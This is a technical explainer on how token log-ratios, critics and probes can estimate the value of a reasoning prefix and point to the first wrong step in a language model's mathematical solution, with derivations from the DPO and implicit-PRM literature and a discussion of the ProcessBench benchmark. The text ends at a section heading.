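# Using a language model's implicit value estimates to find errors in its own reasoning

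## Value, correctness and the task of finding the first wrong step

A language model solving a mathematics problem writes out its reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training the model to reach right answers also produces estimates of how likely the reasoning so far is to lead to one. Some of these estimates are inside the model, and others are in networks trained beside it. They are called implicit value estimates because researchers can compute them from quantities produced by training, even though nobody designed them to be reported to the user. If the estimate falls sharply at one line of a long argument, that line may be where the argument went wrong, so a person checking the work could look there first.

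The value estimate measures the chance of a right final answer, while the person checking wants to know whether the reasoning is sound. A high estimate often accompanies sound reasoning, but a sound step can lower the chance of a right answer, and a false step may barely lower it.

### Traces, policies and outcome labels

A trace is a model's written reasoning, including its answer. A prefix is the question plus whatever the model has written so far. The model uses the prefix to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then a sampler picks one token and appends it, and the process repeats. A rule that turns a prefix into probabilities for the next token is called a policy, written π, so the model is a policy. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a decision process in which the prefix is the state, the next token is the action, and the new state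 is the prefix with that token added. The action can also be a larger unit, and most work on reasoning errors uses a whole step, usually a line or a paragraph.

A reference model is a fixed or earlier model, usually the policy before training. Comparing the probabilities that the trained policy and the reference model assign to the same token measures what training changed.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning needs only questions with known answers. The policy generates several traces for each question. A program checks each trace's final answer, but not its steps, and assigns an outcome label of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A weight update then makes the tokens of successful traces more probable and those of failed traces less probable.

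The same distinction separates outcome reward models, which score a finished reasoning trace, from process reward models (PRMs), which score each step. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), outcome rewards are easy to obtain wherever a program can check answers, but they cannot be used to identify which step caused a failure. Process rewards are denser and harder to collect. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which released the PRM800K dataset, people marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. An explicit PRM learns from such labels. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid step labels in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*. They train a model on outcome labels alone, but define its score as the log-ratio of its own token probabilities to a reference model's. They then compute the same ratio over part of a trace to score single steps, and call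 the result an implicit PRM. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, use "implicit" more loosely, for any PRM trained without step labels.

### Value and advantage

Write *R* for the outcome label that a trace will eventually receive, and *s<sub>t</sub>* for the prefix just before the token or step *a<sub>t</sub>*. With a reward of 0 or 1 that arrives only at the end, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, write the value of a prefix as

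$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}[R = 1 \mid s_t],$$

the probability that policy π, carrying on from that prefix, reaches a correct final answer. The value of an action is the same probability once the action is on the page:

$$Q^{\pi}(s_t, a_t) = \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}[R = 1 \mid s_t, a_t] = V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}).$$

The second equality holds because writing a step does nothing except lengthen the prefix. The advantage of an action is the difference it makes:

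$$A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t) = Q^{\pi}(s_t, a_t) - V^{\pi}(s_t) = V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi}(s_t).$$

The advantage averages to zero over everything the policy might have written at that point, so it measures a step against the policy's average step from the same position. This separates how good the step is from how good the position already was. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a search that keeps the partial solutions with the highest *Q*. The search keeps a step from a strong position that lowered the chance of success by 0.05, and discards a step from a weak position that raised it by 0.20.

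The superscript π matters because a prefix's value depends on the policy that continues it. Setlur and colleagues point out that a very capable policy succeeds after good and bad steps alike, and a very weak one fails after both, so in either case the advantages are close to zero nearly everywhere. A drop in value is therefore informative only for a policy between these extremes.

The true value cannot be observed, but it can be estimated with enough computing power. The standard method, which Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) use in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, is to sample *K* continuations from the prefix and take the share that end in a correct answer. This share is called the Monte Carlo value estimate. A cruder variant, which *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls hard estimation, gives a step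 a 1 if any continuation succeeds and a 0 otherwise. With eight continuations and a true value of 0.5, the standard error of the share is about 0.18, so small drops in value cannot be distinguished from noise. Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Yuan and colleagues count 80 continuations to label one ten-step solution at eight per step. An estimate that training already produces is attractive because it avoids this extra computation.

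Value estimates sometimes fall at a wrong step and rise at a correct one. In one trace from Wang and colleagues, the policy correctly reaches sin²*x* = 0 but then writes that the only solution is *x* = 0, although the sine is zero at every multiple of π. The Monte Carlo estimate falls by 0.992 across that claim. In another trace, the estimate rises by 0.430 across a correct counting step ("Choose 2 of the remaining 4").

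### Valid, promising or rewarded

The relationship between value and correctness is not always this simple. Suppose a small policy writes the three steps below to answer the question "What is 25 × 48?" The correct answer is 1,200. The values are invented but plausible.

| Step | Valid? | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 25 × 48 is the sum of forty-eight 25s, so add them up. | Yes | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.35 |
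| 2. Four 25s make 110, and there are twelve such fours, so the total is 1,320. | No | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| 3. Check: four 25s make 100, so the total is 1,200. | Yes | 0.45 | 0.99 | +0.54 |

Step 1 is true, but the value drops because the step commits the policy to a long addition with many chances for error. Step 2 is false, but the value drops less because this policy often rechecks its sums, and it corrects the error in step 3. A rule that flags the largest drop in value would therefore return step 1, even though step 2 is the first wrong step. Grading only the final answer would mark the whole trace correct.

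Validity is the correctness of the step itself. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, count a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before. This standard does not depend on any policy or on what happens later. Validity is also separate from faithfulness, which *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines as whether the trace reflects what the model relied on internally, because a model can write a sound proof that had little to do with how it got the answer.

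A step's value is the expected future success from that point, so it depends on the policy that continues the reasoning as well as on the step itself. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) say that a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct, while a value model predicts future success. They attribute much of the noise in automatically labelled training data to confusing the two, since continuations can reach right answers from wrong steps and wrong answers from right ones.

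Setlur and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of what a step score is for. They argue that a policy may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to discovering an answer, so a process reward should measure progress rather than correctness. The two groups want to use the score for different purposes. Progress is a reasonable target for guiding search or speeding up training, where only the final answer matters. But someone deciding whether to rely on an argument needs to know whether it is valid, and a value is at best indirect evidence of that.

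What training favoured is a different matter again, because the update rule need not track value step by step. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method that dispenses with a critic, every token of a trace receives the same advantage estimate. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, give it as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{d},$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward of trace *i*, and *r̄* and *d* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in a group of attempts at one question. Suppose the multiplication trace is one of four attempts, three of which end correctly. With rewards of 0 and 1 the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so every token in the trace gets +0.58, the false "four 25s make 110" included. Every token of the failed attempt gets −1.73, however good its opening lines were. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges*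 (2026) makes the same complaint about correct steps that happen to precede an error.

Using the language model Qwen3-32B as judge, Ding and colleagues found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the correct-answer traces from three other models. When they trained one model with reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose steadily while the flawed share stayed near 30%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves that GRPO on average raises the probability of correct reasoning, provided that correct reasoning leads to a right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does and that the groups are large enough for stable estimates. I see no contradiction between these results, because the theorem concerns the average over whole traces, and training could still reward any number of individual false steps when the answer came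 out right.

### Why an overseer wants a location

Checking only the final answer reveals little about whether the individual steps are correct. In the dataset behind *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), 24 of the 154 traces with a correct answer contained a genuine reasoning error, and checking only the answers would miss all of them.

A verdict of "wrong" is not much more useful, because it can cover three situations that call for different responses. Subhnil and colleagues distinguish them by where the model could still have reached the right answer. If hardly any continuation succeeds even from the question alone, the problem may be beyond the model, and it makes sense to find a stronger solver. If the trace was still recoverable at every point they tested, it was a near miss, and sampling again is reasonable. If the trace was recoverable up to some step but not afterwards, the sensible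 response is to go back to that step.

Knowing where an error is also makes it easier to fix. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* that the models of the time were poor at finding mistakes but improved on all five reasoning tasks when given their true location. Models have changed a great deal since 2023, so the result is best read as a reason to treat finding and fixing errors as separate skills. In the user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people also missed small errors with large consequences when they reviewed a verbose display of a computer-using agent's steps. Pointing to one step gives such a reviewer something specific to check, and the reviewer can reject the suggestion if the step is fine.

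### Error localization and ProcessBench

Error localization is the task of identifying the first wrong step of a trace, or reporting that there is none. The task is limited to the first error because later steps can be hard to label. If step 4 computes *x* = 2 when the correct value is 3, step 5 may apply correct algebra to the wrong number, and annotators have no clear way to mark it. Jia and colleagues therefore define correctness for prefixes. Once a prefix contains an error, every extension of it does too.

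The "first wrong step" is only the step where an error enters the reasoning, and the error may not become visible until some steps later. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes this as the difference between an error's origin and its exposure. The step from which a policy does not recover can be different again, since a policy may recover from an early error and fail because of a later one. A method based on value tends to pick out this last kind of step, while the usual benchmark tests whether a method finds the origin.

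That benchmark is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from the Qwen team at Alibaba. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four existing test sets: 400 from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which reach competition or Olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, and one of them, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, also regrouped the text into steps of comparable size. The correct output is the index of the earliest erroneous step, counting from 0, or −1 if every step is sound. Errors include false calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications.

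The annotators had doctoral-level mathematical training, had passed an examination, and could see reference solutions. Three people labelled each trace, with up to two more if they disagreed, and the team discarded the traces on which no three of the five agreed, about 30% of the total. Among the remaining Omni-MATH traces, the first three annotators were unanimous on only 47.8% of the erroneous ones, against 80.1% of the correct ones. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* also reports limited agreement. Where two sets of labels both identified a faulty step, it was the same step 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. Its rules also differ, since an omitted proof does not by itself count as an error. Some of a detector's apparent mistakes will therefore reflect disagreement about where an argument first goes wrong.

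ProcessBench's headline number is an F1 score, though not the usual one built from precision and recall. It is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \, a_{\text{err}} \, a_{\text{cor}}}{a_{\text{err}} + a_{\text{cor}}}.$$

Here *a*<sub>err</sub> is the share of erroneous traces for which the detector returns exactly the right step (an adjacent step does not count), and *a*<sub>cor</sub> is the share of fully correct traces that it leaves unflagged. A detector that never flags a step has accuracies of 0% and 100% and scores 0, where an ordinary average would give it 50%. Accuracies of 50% and 90% give about 64%. A method that scores each step needs a rule to turn those scores into a step index, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a simple threshold, returning the first step whose score falls below 0.5.

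Zheng and colleagues picked equal numbers of traces with right and wrong final answers for the dataset. They found errors in 3.5% of the right-answer traces on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The outcome label is therefore least reliable as a guide to the reasoning on the hardest problems, where a human checker most needs help. The solutions are short, averaging between five and nine steps, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a method will work on the long, self-correcting traces of newer reasoning models.

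### Where a value can be read

Three sources of implicit value are available once training is done:

- **Token log-ratios.** Under conditions that need a derivation of their own, β times the log of the trained model's token probability over the reference model's, summed over a step or a prefix, carries information about value.
- **The policy's own logits or hidden states.** Rafailov and colleagues show that the logits, the raw scores behind the token probabilities, can be treated as action values for some reward, while Subhnil and colleagues train small probe networks to predict success from the model's internal activations.
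- **The critic.** Some reinforcement-learning methods, PPO (proximal policy optimization) among them, train a second network beside the policy to predict value, using the trace's final outcome as the target at every prefix.

For any of these estimates, it matters which model produced it. Yuan and colleagues trained their implicit PRM from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used it to rank solutions by a Mistral model and two Llama models, one of them far larger. The scores came from a separate copy trained for scoring, as in most published log-ratio results. These results don't show whether the deployed policy's own probabilities would have pointed to the same step.

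## What a token log-ratio says about value

A log-ratio compares the probabilities that two models give to the same token. It does not directly measure whether an answer is right. Its link to value comes from the training objective. If training solved a certain optimization problem exactly, the log-ratio at each token equals the change in a quantity closely related to value. The link is weaker and has to be tested if training only came near the solution or solved a different problem.

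### From the training objective to a change in soft value

The derivation starts from a reward combined with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For a single question, write *y* for a complete trace and *R*(*y*) for its reward. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

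The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. The constant β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model even when moving away would increase the reward.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{R(y)/\beta}\right],$$

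where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves it by rewriting the objective as β log *Z* − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π\*. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each trace reweighted by its exponentiated reward.

Rafailov and colleagues take this result from whole traces down to tokens. The soft value *V*\*(*s*) of a prefix is the most that a policy can still earn from there, counting future reward minus future penalty. At each token the policy faces a small version of the same problem, in which the payoff of a token is its immediate reward *r* plus the soft value of the prefix it leads to. The solution has the same form as before:

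$$\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right).$$

Taking logs gives the result on which everything else in this subject rests:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The left side is the log-ratio score of one token. If the only reward comes at the end, *r* is zero for every earlier token, so the score is the change in soft value. The last token follows the same rule if we define the soft value of a finished trace as its reward. When we add the scores over a prefix, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving *V*\*(*s<sub>t</sub>*) − *V*\*(*s*<sub>0</sub>), where *s*<sub>0</sub> is the bare question.

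If training also rewarded individual steps, for example for keeping to a format, the score would mix that reward with the change in soft value, and we could not separate the two from the policy alone. Rafailov and colleagues use the classical theorem that adding Φ(*s<sub>t+1</sub>*) − Φ(*s<sub>t</sub>*) to the reward, for any function Φ of the prefix, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Many different reward schemes therefore produce the same log-ratios.

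With a final reward only, the soft value has a closed form, which *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives:

$$V^*(s) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\left[e^{R(y)/\beta}\right].$$

The average is over continuations sampled from the reference model, even though the trained policy's probabilities are in the numerator of the log-ratio. A perfectly trained policy's log-ratios therefore show how well the *reference* model would have done from each prefix.

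The derivation also assumes that writing a token has only one possible result, a longer prefix. This isn't true for an agent that calls a tool or waits for a user's reply, because it doesn't know what text will come back. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* that the optimal policy's log-ratio score still equals an advantage if *V*\*(*s<sub>t+1</sub>*) is replaced by its average over the possible replies. But the intermediate values no longer cancel when the scores are summed over a prefix. If a search tool returns a misleading page, the soft value drops, but no token's score includes that drop because the policy didn't write the page.

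### The case of right and wrong answers

Let the reward be the outcome label, and write *V*<sup>ref</sup>(*s*) for the reference model's value at prefix *s*. The average in the closed form then has only two terms:

$$V^*(s) = \beta\log\left(1 - V^{\text{ref}}(s) + V^{\text{ref}}(s)\,e^{1/\beta}\right).$$

When β is small, e<sup>1/β</sup> is enormous and the last term swamps the others. The factor e<sup>1/β</sup> is the same at every prefix, so it cancels when one soft value is subtracted from the next, and dividing by β leaves

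$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} \approx \log\frac{V^{\text{ref}}(s_{t+1})}{V^{\text{ref}}(s_t)}.$$

Dymetman proves that as β goes to zero, the optimal policy becomes the reference model conditioned on being right, which means discarding every wrong trace and keeping the right ones in their original proportions. After a given prefix, this filtering makes a token more common if traces that continue with it succeed more often than traces that continue with other tokens. The token's probability is multiplied by the value after the token divided by the value before it.

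Suppose the reference model's value is 0.60 at the question, 0.75 after the first step and 0.03 after the second. The log-ratios, summed over the tokens of each step, are log(0.75/0.60) = +0.22 and log(0.03/0.75) = −3.22. The second step cuts the chance of success by a factor of 25, and the filtered model writes it 25 times less often than the reference model does. The table below, calculated with the exact formula, shows how the result depends on β.

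| β | Log-ratio, step 1 | Log-ratio, step 2 | β × log-ratio, step 1 | β × log-ratio, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.01 | −0.07 | +0.15 | −0.73 |
| 1 | +0.12 | −0.78 | +0.12 | −0.78 |
| 0.23 | +0.22 | −2.87 | +0.05 | −0.66 |
| 0.05 | +0.22 | −3.22 | +0.01 | −0.16 |

With a large β, the score (β times the log-ratio) is close to the ordinary change in value, which is +0.15 and then −0.72. With a small β, the log-ratio is close to the log of the ratio of values. A useful reference point is β = 0.23 because, by Dymetman's formulas, the optimal policy at roughly that setting is right 90% of the time on a question that the reference model gets right 10% of the time.

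The logarithm makes drops between low values stand out more. A fall from 0.03 to 0.0001 gives −5.70, a larger drop than the fall from 0.75 to 0.03, although the trace was almost certainly lost by then. A valid step can also still score worse than a false one. If the small policy that multiplied 25 by 48 in the earlier example were the reference model, its valid but laborious first step would get −0.46 and its false second step −0.29.

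All of this describes the exact optimum, which real training misses in ways that change the log-ratios. One reason is that the network may be unable to represent the optimal policy. Dymetman shows this with a model small enough to compute every quantity exactly. The model writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is right if its first and last tokens match, which makes nine of the 27 sequences right. The policy chooses each token using only the previous one, so it cannot use the first token when choosing the last. At β = 0.2 it puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on just one of them. The filtered model would write the other six right sequences about half the time. The trained policy almost never writes them, so their log-ratios are strongly negative even though they are right. Dymetman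 argues that larger language models face the same pressure, but this is a qualitative prediction without a proof.

The update rule can differ as well. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a method used to train the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models, which replaces β log *Z* with the average reward because *Z* is hard to estimate from a few samples. The resulting update solves a problem with a different penalty. When β is small, the exact and approximate updates both divide the probability of a right trace by about the current success rate. On a wrong trace, they differ greatly. With a success rate of 0.1 and β = 0.02, the exact update gives a log-ratio of about −48 and the approximate one about −5.

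Other popular methods drop the penalty and clip each update to limit how far a token's probability can move. Oh and colleagues argue that the derivation also applies to these methods, because clipping keeps the new policy close to the old one in KL divergence. But the derivation requires the policy to be the optimum of the penalized objective, and a policy can be close to its reference model without its log-ratios equalling any policy's advantages.

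### Training a model to be a scorer

The derivation can also be run backwards. Instead of starting from a known reward and finding the policy, one can start from a policy and read off the reward it implies. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method from 2023, does this. Solving the formula for π\* for the reward gives

$$R(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

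DPO learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred (*y<sup>c</sup>*) and one rejected (*y<sup>r</sup>*). It assumes that the probability of preferring one answer depends on the difference in reward, passed through the logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). Both answers share the same *Z*, so it drops out of the difference, and the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^r)}\right).$$

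Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the model being trained. Minimizing this loss requires no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues show that the trained model's token log-ratios can be interpreted as advantages under some reward function.

Yuan and colleagues extend the idea to their implicit PRM, which learns from single traces with an outcome label ℓ. They train the score of a finished trace, *r*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*) = β log(π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)), like a classifier, with the cross-entropy loss

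$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\,\ell\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(y)\big) - (1-\ell)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\theta(y))\big).$$

The loss favors high scores for right traces and low scores for wrong ones. It doesn't subtract one trace's score from another's, so the term β log *Z* no longer cancels. Yuan and colleagues leave this term out of the score. The argument behind DPO therefore doesn't carry over as it stands, and they offer a different justification.

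### An identity that holds for any two models

That justification is their Proposition 3.1. Write *q<sub>t</sub>* for the log-ratio score summed over the first *t* tokens, *y*<sub>≤*t*</sub>. The proposition states that

$$q_t = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{\le t})}\left[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\right].$$

The score of a prefix is the log of an exponential average of the finished trace's possible scores, taken over the reference model's continuations. This has the same structure as the closed form for the soft value, with the model's own score *r*<sub>θ</sub> in place of the true reward *R*. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a model trained only on whole traces also learns action values for every step.

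The proof is short. By definition, e<sup>*r*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*)/β</sup> is the ratio π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*). Split each probability into a part for the prefix and a part for the rest of the trace, *y*<sub>>*t*</sub>. The prefix part is fixed and comes out of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{\le t})}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}\sum_{y_{>t}}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{>t}\mid y_{\le t})\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{>t}\mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{>t}\mid y_{\le t})}.$$

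π<sub>ref</sub> cancels in the sum, leaving the total probability that π<sub>θ</sub> gives to all possible continuations, which is 1. Taking the log and multiplying by β gives *q<sub>t</sub>*.

For example, suppose the reference model chooses between steps A and B with equal probability, then between endings F and G with equal probability. The other model chooses A with probability 0.8 and, after A, chooses F with probability 0.9. The probability ratio is 0.72/0.25 = 2.88 for the trace A–F and 0.08/0.25 = 0.32 for A–G. Their average is 1.6, which equals the ratio for step A alone, 0.8/0.5. The identity holds regardless of which ending is right.

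The proof requires only that probabilities sum to one and that the reference model gives nonzero probability to anything the other model might write. It doesn't depend on outcome labels or training, so the identity holds equally for a model trained to write in French, a model trained on reversed labels, and two unrelated models that share a vocabulary. For the French model, *q<sub>t</sub>* summarizes how French the rest of the trace is likely to be. The same caution applies to reading a model's logits as action values for *some* reward, since that reward need not be well-behaved. Rafailov and colleagues note that the training data determines how close the learned advantages come to those of the true reward.

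Proposition 3.1 guarantees that prefix scores are consistent with final scores, but not that either tracks correctness. That depends on whether *r*<sub>θ</sub> tracks correctness on unlabelled traces.

Proposition 3.2 needs the same caution. It places *q<sub>t</sub>* between two other summaries of the final scores:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{\le t})}[r_\theta(y)] \;\le\; q_t \;\le\; \max_{y\,\mid\,y_{\le t}} r_\theta(y).$$

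The prefix score approaches the lower bound as β grows and the upper bound as β shrinks. Yuan and colleagues compare the lower bound to the Monte Carlo value estimate, and the upper bound to hard estimation, which counts a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. They argue that the Monte Carlo estimate tends to underestimate a step's value and hard estimation tends to overestimate it, so a score in between could be more accurate than either. But both bounds in the proposition are computed from the model's own scores, so if those scores are wrong, a prefix score between the bounds can be wrong too.

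The two limits also require *r*<sub>θ</sub> to stay fixed while β changes, so each β needs a different trained model. For a given pair of models, changing β multiplies all three quantities by the same factor, so the relative position of *q<sub>t</sub>* between the bounds stays the same. Yuan and colleagues chose β = 0.05 by experiment.

Training on outcome labels can make the log-ratio track value, at least in an ideal case. Suppose the labelled traces come from the reference model, their number is unlimited, and the network can represent any distribution. Let *u*(*y*) be π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*). On wrong traces, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when *u* is zero. On right traces, it keeps falling as *u* rises, but by less and less. Since *u* must average to 1 over the reference model's traces, the total loss is lowest when *u* is zero on all wrong traces and equal across all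 right ones. The optimum is again the reference model filtered for right answers, whatever β is, and the log-ratio of a prefix is then exactly log(*V*<sup>ref</sup>(*s<sub>t</sub>*)/*V*<sup>ref</sup>(*s*<sub>0</sub>)).

DPO on pairs of one right and one wrong trace lacks this property. Its loss approaches zero as the probability of the wrong traces does, however unevenly the model divides its probability among the right ones, so even unlimited data would not determine the score of a prefix. Dymetman describes the same problem in plain reward maximization, where a model that always repeats one right answer gets as much reward as one that keeps the full variety. The flaw may matter little at ordinary training lengths. When Yuan and colleagues used their scorers to pick one solution from several candidates on the MATH test set, the version trained with DPO picked correctly 50.4% of the time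 on average, and the cross-entropy version 48.4%.

### Why the score cannot show that a question is easy

An empty prefix has probability 1 under every model, so its log-ratio score is log 1 = 0 for every question. But the value at that point might be 0.99 for a simple sum and 0.01 for an olympiad problem. The score can't show this difference because, as the derivation shows, it equals *V*\*(*s<sub>t</sub>*) − *V*\*(*s*<sub>0</sub>), which gives the change in value since the start but not the starting value itself.

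Comparing scores between questions can therefore mislead. If the reference model's value falls from 0.95 to 0.90 on an easy question and rises from 0.05 to 0.10 on a hard one, the small-β formula gives log-ratios of −0.05 and +0.69. The prefix on the hard question scores much higher, even though it has a 90% chance of ending in a wrong answer.

The starting value can be estimated separately. Its closed form averages over the reference model, so, as *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) points out, one can sample several answers from that model and average over them. This takes one batch of samples per question, whereas a Monte Carlo estimate needs a batch for every step. The estimate restores the zero point only if the log-ratios are accurate.

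A related limit concerns finished traces. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. Applied to traces from the reference model, it gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] \;\le\; \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \beta\log 1 = 0.$$

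The average score of the reference model's answers cannot be positive, even on a question that it gets right 99 times in 100. Rafailov and colleagues write this average as −β KL(π<sub>ref</sub>‖π<sub>θ</sub>) and use it to explain why scores fell during DPO training. When they first fine-tuned a model on the preferred answers and then ran DPO, the scores of both preferred and rejected answers fell, while the gap between them widened. The training was working, but the average score starts at zero, when the two models are identical, and cannot rise above it.

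On traces that the trained model writes, the inequality reverses. The average score is β KL(π<sub>θ</sub>‖π<sub>ref</sub>), which is never negative, even if all the model's answers are wrong. The sign of a total score therefore depends partly on which model wrote the trace.

Because of these limits, the classifier's output σ(*r*<sub>θ</sub>) on new traces is not the probability that a trace is right, though it may still rank solutions to one question in the right order. The cross-entropy loss treats it as that probability, but with β = 0.05 an output of 0.9 requires π<sub>θ</sub> to give the trace e<sup>44</sup> times the probability that π<sub>ref</sub> does. Since the ratio averages to 1 over samples from the reference model, fewer than one in 10<sup>19</sup> of them can reach that level. Even at the optimum, a right answer to a question with a reference success rate of 0.60 gets an output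 of about 0.51. Training can push the output well above this for traces it has seen, because each one is a tiny part of the distribution.

### How a few labels leave the blame open

Both losses depend on a trace only through its total score. Consider a wrong trace of three steps, and two models that give it these log-ratio scores:

| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
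| First | −0.1 | −5.8 | −0.1 | −6.0 |
| Second | −5.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −6.0 |

Both models have the same cross-entropy loss on this trace, but the first model's scores put the error at step 2 and the second's put it at step 1. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen et al., 2026) calls step credit "weakly identified" because many ways of dividing a total among the tokens fit the same outcome label. Training may settle on a division that reflects formatting or some other feature that happened to correlate with success.

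The final scores *r*<sub>θ</sub> of all complete traces determine the score of every prefix. They give π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*) for each trace, and adding these probabilities over the traces that begin with a given prefix gives that prefix's probability, and so its score. The two models in the table must therefore give different final scores to some other traces. With β = 1 for simplicity, Proposition 3.1 implies that the exponentiated final scores of the reference model's continuations from step 1 average e<sup>−0.1</sup> = 0.90 under the first model and e<sup>−5.5</sup> = 0.004 under the second. Under the second model, at most 0.4% of these continuations can score zero or above. Labelling a handful of these continuations would show which model was closer to the truth.

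But training sets contain few such continuations. Yuan and colleagues used eight traces for each of about 33,000 questions, and two traces for the same question usually diverge early, after which each prefix has only one continuation and one label. The split among the later steps then depends on how the network generalizes from other questions. This may work well, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. Sampling several continuations from every prefix would supply the missing data, but it would require the computation that implicit scores were supposed to save. Gao and colleagues instead change the loss so that it applies the outcome label to every prefix of a trace.

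The few published visualizations of token scores fit this account. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO to summarize Reddit posts, then altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The token scores changed noticeably at both errors and barely elsewhere. This is encouraging because the training data compared only whole summaries. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows a less encouraging case, in which a DPO-trained model gave lower scores to several wrong tokens, such as a mistaken "13", but nearly uniform scores to the rest of the answer. Both are chosen examples, so they don't show how often the scores find an error.

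*Se-DPO* (2026) tracked token scores through a training run. The ranking of all tokens by score size steadily approached the final ranking, but the top 20% at earlier points in training only partly overlapped with the final top 20%. Error localization relies on these extreme scores, so the step identified as wrong may depend on when the scorer's training stopped.

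## Computing step scores and flagging a step

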